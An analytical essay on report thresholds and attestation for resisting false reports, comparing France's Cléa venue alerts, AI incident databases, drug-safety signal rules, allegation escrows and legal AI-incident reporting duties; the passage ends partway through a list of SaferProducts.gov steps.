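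A French figure is evidence against Syverson's argument but does not refute it. *COVID-19*, published by Santé publique France, the national public health agency, defines a cluster as at least three cases within seven days in the same community or gathering. According to its headline, only 10 percent of infections were linked to clusters. However, an infection caught at a party would not count as linked if nobody traced the other guests. An app with a threshold has the same problem, because it can warn people only about the clusters it detects.

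Varying the threshold by venue can recover some of the loss. Syverson suggests that two infected people might be enough in a small, badly ventilated salon but too few on a street corner. At a threshold of two, however, a single false report triggers an alert that would not otherwise have gone out 16 percent of the time in the Poisson example, ten times as often as at three. The lower threshold would warn the salon's customers earlier, but it would also make it easier for a competitor to fake a warning.

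### The French system

France deployed something close to a cluster rule. Its app, TousAntiCovid, already sent Bluetooth alerts through the ROBERT protocol. In June 2021 it added TousAntiCovid Signal, which sent venue alerts through the Cléa (Cluster Exposure Verification) protocol. Visitors to bars, restaurants, nightclubs and gyms scanned a QR code. If three visitors who were there at the same time later declared a positive test, the app treated the venue as a cluster, according to the Ministère de la Santé's *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid* (2022). Other visitors from that time received a red alert telling them to isolate and get tested immediately.

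But one positive could also trigger an orange alert, with instructions to get tested immediately, limit contacts and watch for symptoms. So a single fabricated positive could still have sent a roomful of people for tests, though it could not alone have triggered an instruction to isolate.

Orange alerts went to people who had shared a venue with the infected person when that person might have been contagious, starting two days before symptoms began. The other alert covered visits between three and fourteen days before symptoms. For these, the app looked for places where several people might have caught the virus from the same source, and a single report had no effect. This part of France's rule worked much like Syverson's.

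The threshold depended partly on users' honesty, however, because they supplied the date of their first symptoms. Someone who gave a false date could move a visit from the period that required three reports into the period that required one.

Cléa's designers made it harder to claim a false visit, though that may not have been their aim. According to Lueks and colleagues, the protocol uses hardware at the venue to display QR codes that change, for example every day, so someone with last week's code could not use it to claim a visit today. They discuss this as protection for visitors' privacy, and warn that it is expensive and fails if venues do not change the codes. *TousAntiCovid (TAC), ROBERT, DÉSIRÉ et CLÉA* (Roca, 2021), a talk by one of the protocol's designers, presents the search for potential cluster venues as one of Cléa's functions but does not discuss false clusters.

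Relatively few people used the venue feature. Between 10 September and 28 November 2021, users scanned about 1.18 million venue codes, and venue alerts made up about 15 percent of the app's 164,279 notifications. In an October survey of 54,466 users, 3 percent named the venue feature as one of the two they used most. The Ministère de la Santé thinks some venues had stopped displaying the code.

Low participation makes a threshold of three harder to reach than a threshold of one. The ministry estimated that 38 percent of app users who tested positive declared it in the app. If three infected users had been in the same bar and each decided independently whether to declare, all three would have done so only about 5 percent of the time. All three would also have had to scan the code to count toward the threshold.

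The ministry's figures on results are limited. Among users who had agreed to share statistics, 809 declared a positive test within 14 days of an alert. Only 34 of them, about 4 percent, had received a venue alert, although venue alerts made up 15 percent of notifications. This comparison is somewhat biased against venue alerts, because anyone who qualified for both kinds received the Bluetooth alert. The totals also combine orange and red alerts, so they cannot show whether waiting for three positives made an alert more accurate.

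The ministry counted about 2.5 times as many venues in the search for shared sources, which required three positives, as in the tracing of contagious visitors, which required one. The search covered twelve days of each person's history, against four or five for contagious visits, and this difference alone would produce a ratio of about 2.5. If the search had counted only venues with three positives, the ratio would probably have been lower, so the count probably includes many venues with only one or two reports.

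People who declared a positive test after a red alert did so a median of 11 days after receiving it, compared with 6 days for orange alerts and 4 for Bluetooth alerts. The ministry attributes the longer delay to the wait for three declarations, but that wait comes before the alert, so it should shorten the time between the alert and a positive test. Perhaps some of these people caught the virus elsewhere after the alert. The group included at most a few dozen people, so the difference could also be due to chance.

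According to the Ministère de la Santé's *FAQ Technique de TousAntiCovid*, France ended digital contact tracing in January 2023, after about a year and a half of venue alerts. The ministry does not mention any attempt to fake a cluster.

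## Whether thresholds work for reports of AI harm

A cluster rule counts people who were in the same place at the same time. Each has their own test result, so three positives from the same party are three pieces of evidence about that party. Many AI harms have no comparable group to count. If a scammer clones a woman's voice and phones her father for money, only the father hears the call, and a rule that required three reports would permanently exclude the case.

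A threshold for AI harm could apply to the number of accounts of one event, separate events involving the same system, or people affected by one event. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) handle each of these numbers differently.

### What AIID counts

AIID needs only one account of an event to meet its threshold. Atherton and McGregor require at least one source that clearly supports the date, system, mechanism and harm. To open a record, they prefer a public document such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, followed by independent journalism. But they allow a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. Since editors can preserve a post without corroborating it, one person's uncorroborated post could in principle open a record.

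AIID groups reports of the same event under one incident, so fifty articles about one hoax count as one incident, provided editors notice that they describe the same event.

AIID classes a distinct event as a variant if it involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because they expected generative AI to make the number of incidents rise very steeply. They also wanted large collections of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use in safety tests. If the system involved in one of two similar events is unknown, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to link the records as related instead.

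In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) use the term "multiplicity" for the underlying problem that one system can fail many people in nearly the same way. A popular chatbot that seldom invents facts can still mislead thousands of users. Reports of crashes involving one model of car often lack the technical details needed to distinguish the crashes, so investigators group them.

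A set of variants is the closest thing in AIID to a cluster event, but an editor has to judge whether two chatbot failures had the same cause, whereas software can check whether two phones were in the same bar at nine o'clock. The editor's judgement is often unreliable. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product may change substantially while keeping its name.

Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat the number of people affected as a substitute for harm. Thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage show that it was widespread, but not that it hurt anyone. If the outage interrupted emergency care, one affected hospital would be enough to establish harm. In a cluster design, by contrast, the number of infected people is itself the evidence of danger.

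### What a higher threshold would stop, and what it would hide

Under the one-source rule, an invented transcript in which a named company's chatbot tells a user with diabetes to stop taking insulin could become a public record with the company's name on it. If AIID required three sources with separate knowledge of the event, it would keep out reports from a lone hoaxer and many honest mistakes, such as a report from someone who blames an algorithm for a clerk's decision.

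Waiting for more sources also does less harm in a database than in exposure notification, where a late alert may arrive after its recipient has infected others. Most readers of AIID are looking for patterns and can wait a month, unless the report concerns a fault that is still hurting people.

The main drawback of a higher threshold is that it would exclude true cases, and how many it excludes depends on how many people could report each harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person affected independently has a 5 percent chance of producing a public report.

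| People affected | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 88% |

A threshold of three would miss few of the harms that affect hundreds of people but nearly all of those that affect ten or fewer. Some harms that affect very few people are among the worst. For example, a chatbot conversation that ends in a suicide has one human participant, and the family may never find the transcript.

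Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it. A shocking chatbot reply to an articulate English speaker has a good chance of passing every filter. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that probably won't, because it penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No resident has the money to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

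Their study of chatbots and self-harm suggests how much goes unrecorded. They estimate that in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them. AIID had six matching individual cases. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and most of these conversations presumably did not lead to injury. But the gap is still very large, and a threshold based on press reports would widen it, because a harm that attracts three articles is usually one that journalists already find interesting.

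Some harms have no individual witness. Paeth and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems that reinforce inequality across a whole population, where no single user could tell they had been affected. In other cases, the count depends on how editors divide up the harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record this as one incident or as one per family. Given the same evidence, a threshold that counted incidents would exclude the scandal under the first choice and include it under the second.

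Requiring three reports before publishing any record therefore seems a bad policy for AIID. It would exclude many real harms in order to stop lone fabrications, of which the database has no documented case. The policy might make more sense if fabrication became common, but it would still depend on editors being able to tell three independent reports from one report repeated three times.

### Independent reports and copies

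Suppose an editor thinks, before seeing any report, that an alleged event has a 10 percent chance of being real. In odds, this is 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report is four times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it did not. This factor of four is the report's likelihood ratio, and each independent report multiplies the odds by it. Three independent reports give odds of

(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9,

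which is a probability of 64/73, or 88 percent.

Now suppose two of the three reports copy the third. The copying websites would have run the story whether or not it was true, so their articles add no evidence. The odds that the story is true are then 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 31 percent. The event would meet a threshold of three reports in both cases, although in the second the story is probably false.

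Real coverage often falls between these extremes. If the second and third outlets each phoned the witness before running the story, their articles might each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would bring the probability to 50 percent. A count also undervalues strong evidence. A company's written admission might have a likelihood ratio of 64, as much as the three independent reports together, but it would count as only one document.

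Copies are common in news. Agencies sell the same story to many papers, websites rewrite each other's articles, and reporters quote the same viral post. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to avoid rewrites that add no reporting, and not to replace a useful variety of sources with syndicated copies. They also ask editors to consider whether a source is the developer, the injured person, a regulator, an opponent in court or a journalist.

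These questions help an editor judge how far to trust each source, but they may not reveal that two sources share an origin. Two newspapers with no stake in a dispute can both rely on the same plaintiff's lawyer. To detect this, an editor has to trace each article back to whoever saw what happened.

Coordinated reports are even harder to handle, because the people behind them hide the connection. One person could use ten accounts to describe ten bad experiences with a chatbot, so separate names don't guarantee separate knowledge. Different wording is also weak evidence of independence, now that a language model can rephrase a story in seconds. A false report to a database may need only text, whereas a false reporter in a cluster design needs at least a phone with a suitable location history.

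### Article counts in the OECD monitor

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) has to use software to detect duplicates. According to the OECD, after Event Registry groups the articles about an event, a model turns a summary of the event into a list of numbers, or vector. The software then finds the ten existing events whose summaries have the highest cosine similarity to the new one, meaning that their vectors point in the closest direction. A language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of the ten. If not, AIM creates a new entry.

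The OECD describes no minimum number of articles for an entry, so nobody would need to inflate the count to get a false story in. Extra copies could still affect whether AIM calls it an incident or a hazard, because AIM uses the most common label among the articles. This method assumes that each article is a separate description of the event, but three websites could carry the same press release and outnumber two newspapers that did their own reporting.

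The title and summary are better protected, because AIM bases them on three articles and favours outlets that rank highly in their country when it picks those articles. A few obscure websites could not easily displace a national newspaper, but they would supply all three articles if no other outlets covered the story.

Copies could also distort research that relies on the monitor. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares themes by their share of coverage. A burst of copied stories about deepfakes could therefore lower privacy's share, even if journalists wrote about privacy as much as before.

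Duplicates already distort AIM's totals, even without deliberate false reports. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about a general problem rather than one event, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. The raw matches rose nearly tenfold, but the remaining cases are too few to establish any trend. An alarm set at five entries a year would have gone off in both years on the raw results and in neither on the cleaned ones.

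### Drug safety

Drug regulators have used thresholds on reports of harm for decades. Doctors and others send reports of suspected side effects to databases such as the UK's Yellow Card scheme. A single report usually proves little, because the patient might have fallen ill without the drug. Regulators therefore look for a reaction that appears unusually often among the reports about one drug.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple way to do this with the Yellow Card data. Here is an invented example for a new drug and liver injury.

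| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 3 percent of the reports about the new drug and 1 percent of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first percentage divided by the second:

PRR = (6/200) / (1,000/100,000) = 3.

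A high ratio could arise by chance, so Evans and colleagues also used the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the numbers in the table depart from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. A value of 4 or more would occur by chance a little less than one time in twenty. The value for this table is about 8.

Evans and colleagues flagged a drug and a reaction as a signal if the PRR was at least 2, chi-squared was at least 4 and there were at least three cases. The invented drug passes all three tests. Other rules are similar. One study listed by EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, also required three reports, but instead of the other two tests, it required the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the PRR to be above 1.

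When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 newly marketed drugs with high levels of reporting, they found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70 percent were already known side effects, and 13 percent were probably due to the disease the drug was treating. The other 17 percent, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

In drug safety, the threshold determines what experts look at next. The database accepts and keeps reports even if they never form a signal, and crossing the threshold does not send a warning to patients. A cluster alert goes straight to the public, so a false alarm there does much more harm. In a draft guideline, EMA calls the flagged pairs "signals of disproportionate reporting", which describes the reports without implying anything about the drug.

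The minimum of three cases provides much of the protection against a lone false report. Suppose a drug already has ten reports, and a rare reaction makes up one in every thousand reports about other drugs. One false report of that reaction would produce a PRR of about 91 and a chi-squared of about 88, and would fail only the three-case minimum.

Three false reports can be enough to create a signal, as in a cluster design with a threshold of three. If the new drug in the table had only two reports of liver injury among 200, its PRR would be 1. Adding three invented cases would create a signal by raising the PRR to about 2.5 and chi-squared to about 4.4. With the correction that statisticians often apply to small counts, a signal would require four invented cases.

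False reports can also lower a ratio, which they cannot do to a simple count. If someone added 200 reports of headaches and rashes for the drug in the table, the six real cases of liver injury would fall to 1.5 percent of its reports, and the signal would disappear. That breaks the assumption that the other reports about a drug are a fair basis for comparison.

Honest reports can also mislead. A doctor, a patient and the manufacturer may each report the same illness, and unless someone merges their reports, one case meets the minimum of three. When law firms advertise for clients who took a certain drug, many people may report old injuries within a few weeks, and the sudden increase reflects the advertising rather than a change in the drug.

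The AI harms that most resemble side effects are repeated faults in widely used products, where it takes many cases to learn much. Examples include a legal research tool that invents citations and a car that brakes on an empty motorway. An analyst could check whether self-harm makes up a larger share of the incidents for one chatbot than for others. This would not require user numbers for each chatbot, which companies rarely publish in enough detail.

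AIID is probably too small for thresholds to work, because the 1,460 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues found there around May 2026 were spread over every kind of AI system. Many records do not identify the model, and news coverage favours famous companies. Thresholds would suit a larger collection of complaints, such as one run by a regulator that can require developers to hand them over. The regulator could accept every complaint, however weakly supported, and apply a threshold only when deciding which product to investigate.

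### Allegation escrows

Thresholds can also protect the people who report. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed a system for victims of sexual harassment who are afraid to be the first to complain. A victim gives an accusation to an intermediary, who keeps it secret until a set number of people have accused the same person, then forwards all the accusations together.

Filing in secret also makes copied accusations less likely. When an accusation is public, later accusers may imitate it, deliberately or not. People who file in secret do not know what others have said, so similar details in two accounts are better evidence that both are true. Ayres and Unkovic concede that collusion may be a greater risk with secret filing than with public complaints. An investigator would have to look for evidence against collusion, such as two accusers having attended the university in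 different years and living in different cities.

They simulated the effect at an imaginary university where some professors harass up to four students each, using guesses gathered informally from professors and students. Without an escrow, a harasser had a 27.3 percent chance of being investigated. With an escrow that released accusations once there were two, the chance rose to 31.2 percent, although nearly three-quarters of the escrowed accusations were never matched.

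Raising the threshold from two to three left 97.1 percent of accusations unmatched and made investigations 2.7 percent less likely than with no escrow, whereas a threshold of two had made them more likely. Whatever the threshold, a professor who harassed only one student was less likely to be investigated with the escrow, because some victims who would have complained openly filed in secret instead.

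The simulation includes no false accusations, so it measures how a threshold affects investigations of true accusations but not how well it screens out false ones. The results depend on how reluctant victims are to complain. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70 percent would complain on their own, even a threshold of two complaints slightly reduced the number of investigations. They would let victims bypass the escrow at any time. They also warn that authorities might come to ignore lone accusers, which would in effect let every harasser offend once without consequences.

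Some people with evidence or suspicions of AI harm are in a similar position, and may be willing to speak only if colleagues do too. An employee at an AI company may know that managers concealed a safety test, or warehouse workers may suspect that their employer's scoring software marks them down for taking sick leave. Matching should be easier when the complaint concerns a widely used product, because the same fault may have affected thousands of people. A report of a single cloned-voice call by an unknown scammer would probably never be matched.

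*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which each accuser chooses a threshold. The system releases a group of matching accusations only when the group is at least as large as every threshold in it. Suppose three people accuse the same manager and choose thresholds of two, three and five. The system releases nothing, because a group of all three is too small for the threshold of five, and a group of the first two is too small for the threshold of three. If a fourth person accuses the manager with a threshold of three, the system releases the accusations with thresholds of two, three and three, and continues to hold the one with a threshold of five.

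Arun and colleagues think that a threshold of two may be right for many cases of sexual misconduct, but that someone who accuses an employer or a government might want 50, 500 or even 5,000 others to join them. Numbers this large may make a reporter feel safe, but they have little to do with how many reports should convince a reader. An employee with a copy of the buried safety test already has strong evidence, but might still want fifty colleagues to sign because the company can't easily dismiss them all.

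A threshold may also change how wrongdoers and witnesses behave. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models an employer who has two opportunities to break the law, each seen by a different employee. Employees who accuse the employer risk retaliation, especially if the judge does not convict. The judge convicts if the employer is likely enough to have committed at least one offence. Conviction carries a severe punishment.

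In this model, the judge ends up convicting only when both employees accuse the employer. The employer responds by committing at most one offence. An employee who sees an offence can then infer that the other employee saw nothing and probably won't speak, so accusing looks dangerous. An employee who saw nothing has more reason to expect an accusation from the other, which makes a false one safer. Accusations become less informative, and offences become more common. With more witnesses the problem gets worse, and the judge learns less even from all the reports together.

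Pei and Strulovici find that judging each accusation separately avoids this, and that a milder punishment can too, if a single accusation then has some chance of leading to a conviction. Their argument applies best to deliberate conduct. For example, a company that knew a regulator would act on three complaints might settle the first two privately. But a chatbot's accidental errors do not become rarer because a threshold is near, and an entry in AIID is not a severe punishment. The problem would be more serious if a set number of records automatically led to a fine.

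The best-known working escrow is run by Callisto, a US non-profit for survivors of sexual assault at colleges. Survivors enter something that identifies the assailant, such as a social media handle, and the system records a match when at least two people enter the same one. A threshold of two makes sense if most assailants attack more than once. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) cite an estimate that repeat offenders commit about 91 percent of assaults at US universities.

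Pei and Strulovici quote Keith Hiatt of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, who feared that Callisto might entrench the attitude that women need corroboration to be believed. A rule requiring three reports of an AI harm could similarly lead people to doubt a lone user whose report is true.

Callisto does not treat a match as proof either. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, assailants often enter their own identifiers, presumably to find out whether anyone has accused them. One such entry and one real report are enough for a match. Callisto therefore sends matches to a legal counsellor, not to the police or the university. The counsellor checks whether each report is valid, then contacts the survivors separately to explain their options.

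## Who can vouch for a report

Callisto's counsellor looks into whether an individual report is valid, which a threshold cannot do. A counsellor who confirms a report provides an attestation, which is a statement by a trusted party, or a cryptographic proof, that some part of a report is true. For AI harm, an attestation could cover the reporter's identity (the reporter is a real person who hasn't already reported under another name), the event (what the report describes took place), or the cause (an AI system helped to bring the event about).

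In exposure notification, a health authority issues a one-time upload code for a positive test. The code is rough evidence of both who is reporting and what happened, because one code normally means one person and one infection. No single body does the same for AI harm. A laboratory tests the patient before anyone sends an exposure warning, but nobody routinely examines the victim, the conversation and the AI system before an incident report arrives.

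### How verification codes worked

German test centres gave patients a QR code when they took the swab. According to the *Datenschutzerklärung Corona-Warn-App*, the app's early privacy notice from the Robert Koch-Institut, the national public health institute, the app scanned the code, scrambled the number in it and sent the result to a server, which returned a digital key. The server gave out only one key per number, so nobody else could use the same QR code to look up the test result. The laboratory filed its finding under the same scrambled number. The app could not upload anything without a valid transaction number (TAN). After a positive result, it used its key to request one, and the server checked the laboratory's finding before issuing it.

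The last of these steps had a flaw that let someone obtain many codes from one positive test. Morio and colleagues checked the fix, which was to allow only one TAN per key.

People who had not received their result through the app could ring a hotline. An operator asked questions to judge whether the call was plausible, then rang back with a code. According to the notice, the questions were meant to prevent abusive reports. On this route, the attestation seems to have been only as reliable as the operator's judgement of the call.

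France's codes were easier to misuse. The server produced them in batches, in advance, for health professionals to hand out. When Morio and colleagues ran their own copy of the server, one sheet contained codes for ten days, each valid for eight days. A code printed before the patient arrives cannot be tied to that patient, so the system had to assume that whoever held a code had tested positive, which could be false if someone stole a sheet. The codes also did not record when the patient became contagious, so a patient with a modified phone could report contacts from the past two weeks even if the authority wanted to trace only the past three days.

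Morio and colleagues consider health authorities a much easier target than the central server, because there are many of them and they are hard to secure. An attestation can fail in any office that can issue one.

Syverson treats codes as an optional defence against strong attackers and suggests tying each code to the phone the person brought to the test. A nation-state with a thousand simulated phones would then need a thousand authorised positive results, though it might get them by corrupting the staff, their computers or the tests. Codes also require people to wait for authorised staff, even though anyone can use and read the simplest tests.

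The wait was a serious problem in many places. Drawing partly on their own work on these apps, Masel, Petrie and colleagues report in *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification* (2023) that contact tracers had to issue codes by phone and could not keep up when cases surged. Colorado switched to text messages, and other US states followed. The Washington State Department of Health announced in *Get a text, click the link* (2021) that from 11 January everyone in the state who tested positive would receive a code by text. According to Masel and colleagues, the number of codes used in Washington rose from 1.8 to 9.6 percent of all cases. Many of the people who did not use a code had presumably never switched the system on.

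Some places issued codes easily. In a Zurich study from 2020 and 2021, *Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications With Earlier Time*, 92 percent of the 243 infected app users said they had received a code, and 96 percent of those had uploaded it. People who join a study are probably more cooperative than average. Germany connected its app to more than 10,000 test providers, so the result and the authorisation could arrive together. The delay therefore came largely from how authorities issued the codes. But in a small island pilot where tracers were not overwhelmed, only 64 percent of people with a code used it.

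### When apps accepted home tests

Every authority that used the Apple and Google system accepted only verified results at launch. Masel and colleagues mention a fear that, before the US election of November 2020, a coordinated group might mix with voters of one party and then report false positives in time to keep them at home on election day.

Once home tests were common and contacts no longer had to quarantine, many authorities let people report their own results. Alaska COVID ENX's *Self Report* describes the limits that replaced laboratory confirmation. The user entered a phone number and the test date, and declared that the result was positive. The system texted that phone a code that was valid for 15 minutes. It could then keep a cryptographically protected version of the number for up to 90 days and block further reports from the same device.

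Alaska had in effect stopped confirming tests and kept only a weak check on identity, which was that each report needed a different phone number. Under a cluster rule with a threshold of three, a lone attacker would need three numbers, which is a minor obstacle.

Washington also accepted self-reports alongside codes from the health department. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* (Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the system generated 1,089,000 notifications from the 155,000 cases users reported in the year to February 2022, or about seven per case. A false report from an average user would have produced about seven false warnings.

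Germany changed its rule very late. *Warnung auch bei positivem Selbsttest*, an article on PTA IN LOVE, a news site for pharmacy assistants, says that version 3.0 of the app would accept positive self-tests and was planned for release on 18 January 2023. According to the German government's *Corona-Warn-App to go into hibernation mode*, users could warn others only until 30 April, so the option lasted a little over three months.

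There seems to be no public record of anyone misusing self-reports in these places, but this is weak evidence that nobody did. A false self-report looks the same as a true one, so Elder and colleagues could not have excluded it from their case count. By then a false alert also had much less effect, because it no longer sent people into quarantine. The fear about the 2020 election may therefore have been reasonable even if nothing happened in 2022.

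Masel and colleagues now think it might have been better to accept self-reports from the start, with a milder message. Recipients would learn that the result was self-reported and would not have to quarantine.

### Sybil identities and stolen names

Identity checks are most useful where someone counts reports. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

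A 19-year-old college student used software and invented names to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality. These names were Sybil identities, because one person controlled them all. A campaign against net neutrality, funded by broadband companies, accounted for more than 8.5 million comments. It hired marketing firms to recruit supporters, but several of them instead put real people's names and addresses on comments without their consent.

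Checking names against a list of residents would have caught the names the student invented but not the marketing firms' comments, which used real people's names. To catch those, the FCC would have had to confirm that each person had sent the comment, for instance by requiring a reply from their email address. It had an email check, but the Pew Research Center found that only 3 percent of comments had definitely gone through it.

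The fakes may not have changed the outcome, since a US agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not how many people make them. Similarly, an editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID) opens a record because of the evidence, so ten submitters with the same article have no more influence than one, and identity checks would add little.

Identity checks would matter much more for a large collection of complaints if products were investigated once complaints about them reached a threshold. Requiring a confirmed phone number would make it harder to invent complainants, and requiring a government identity document would make it harder still. Neither would stop fifty real people from agreeing to tell the same false story.

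### Who could confirm an AI harm

The table compares an upload code with the parties that might vouch for a report of AI harm.

| Source of attestation | Identity | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health authority's upload code | Roughly, one code per patient | The positive test | No, phones work out who was nearby |
| AI developer | The account, not always the person | What the system produced | Often well placed to judge, but has an interest |
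| Court | The parties to the case | If it reaches a finding | If the dispute depends on it |
| Signed transcript | No | The exchange of words | No |
| Membership scheme | The member organisation | The member's word | The member's word |

A chatbot's developer can often see which model answered, what instructions the user had given and what came before the disputed line, but it cannot see what the user did afterwards. Suppose someone says that a chatbot told them to stop taking insulin and that they ended up in hospital. The developer can confirm the advice and the hospital can confirm the admission, but neither alone can establish that the advice led to the admission.

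Developers also have a reason to deny harm, so an admission from one is much better evidence than a bare denial. A denial is stronger evidence if the developer lets an outsider inspect the logs. Sometimes there are no logs, because the developer has deleted them or the user ran a downloadable model on their own computer. If a scammer runs a model that way to clone a voice for a phone call, the developer knows nothing about the call.

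Courts have less of a stake, and they can compel people to produce evidence. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York found that two lawyers had submitted a brief citing cases that did not exist. The lawyers admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The ruling covers identity, the event and the cause, partly because the false citations were in the court's own files.

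A ruling can also establish that an event happened without establishing its cause. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had misinformed them about bereavement fares. The passenger had a screenshot, and the tribunal accepted that the chatbot had given the wrong answer, but the airline provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. An editor who relied on the ruling would know that an automated system had misled someone, but not whether most readers would call that system AI.

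Most disputes never reach a ruling, because the parties settle without a finding or the victim cannot afford to sue. Until a judge rules, a court filing shows little more than that someone has made an allegation and is prepared to defend it.

Regulators can replace the question of cause with one that has a definite answer. Since 2021 the US road safety agency has required car makers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company doesn't have to decide whether the software was to blame. The rule covers some crashes that the software did not cause, but it makes it harder for the company to explain a crash away.

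#### Transcripts that others can verify

Several chatbot companies let users publish a conversation at a link on the company's website. A reader who opens the link can be fairly sure that the company's system produced the text, which a screenshot cannot establish. But the page may leave out instructions that the user saved in their settings, and the user can usually delete the page later.

A developer could instead attach a digital signature to the conversation, so that anyone could check whether it had been altered. To expose a staged transcript, the signature would have to cover everything the model received, including hidden instructions and earlier messages. A signature on the last answer alone would help a hoaxer, who could present a genuine quotation without the request that produced it. But a user in distress may not want to publish a whole conversation to prove one line. If the developer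 signed the messages as a numbered sequence, the user could withhold some and readers could still see where the gaps were.

TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, can produce a related proof without the developer's cooperation. A third party helps set up the encrypted connection between the user and a website, without seeing the contents, and can later confirm what the site sent. The reader has to trust the third party. Either kind of proof authenticates only the text of a conversation, so someone who has never had diabetes could get one for a genuine conversation about insulin.

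#### Membership schemes

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Organisations that contribute can join a trusted group that exchanges anonymised accounts of attacks and failures. MITRE knows who the contributors are even if other members do not, which makes a stream of invented reports unlikely. The evidence that an event happened, and why, still comes largely from the member's own account. The scheme suits companies that have been attacked better than people who have been harmed, such as the woman whose cloned voice fooled her father, because they are not members.

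*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for reports of AI security incidents and a body to review and label the reports. It models this body on the organisations that assign standard numbers to software vulnerabilities. Many of those organisations are software companies that number the flaws in their own products. They know the products well, but they have the same conflict of interest as an AI developer that reviews complaints about its own chatbot.

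### What the law requires companies to report

CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between mandatory reports by organisations, voluntary reports, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Under a mandatory scheme, the reporter's identity is known and a company that lies may face a penalty, but the company still supplies the account of what happened.

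Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act sets up a scheme of this kind, requiring providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they occurred. These include deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. So the provider, which has the most to lose from a finding against its system, makes the first judgement about cause. In any case, it must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

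Someone harmed by a system cannot file an Article 73 report, but under Article 85 anyone who believes a company has broken the Act may complain to a national authority. CSET compared several initiatives, including the EU's original proposal and those of Brazil and Canada, and found that only China's provided for reports from the public.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 for most uses. Article 73 therefore probably binds few companies, if any, in December 2026. Bieringer and colleagues, whose comparison of databases runs to July 2026, also treat mandatory reporting under the Act as still to come. Since August 2025, a narrower duty under Article 55 has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

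California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined by the very large amount of computing used to train them. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report to the Office.

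The definition excludes most of what AIID records. It covers, for example, the loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify, and neither would a deepfake of a political candidate.

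California exempts these reports from its public records law, and its first annual summary, which will be anonymised, is not due until 2027. Only officials would therefore see a false report from the public. That protects the company named in the report, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how officials handled a true one.

### The SaferProducts.gov procedure

Since March 2011, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has run SaferProducts.gov, a database where ordinary people can report harm from products such as cots, heaters and power tools. The manufacturer gets a chance to object before a report is published. The law sets out the following steps.

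1. A consumer, doctor, public official or member of a few other groups describes the product and the harm, names the manufacturer, gives contact details and declares that the report is true to the best of their knowledge.
2. The commission sends the report to the manufacturer, within five business days if practicable. It withholds the reporter's name unless the reporter agrees to share it.
3. The manufacturer may add a comment or claim that the report is materially inaccurate. It has to support such a claim with evidence.
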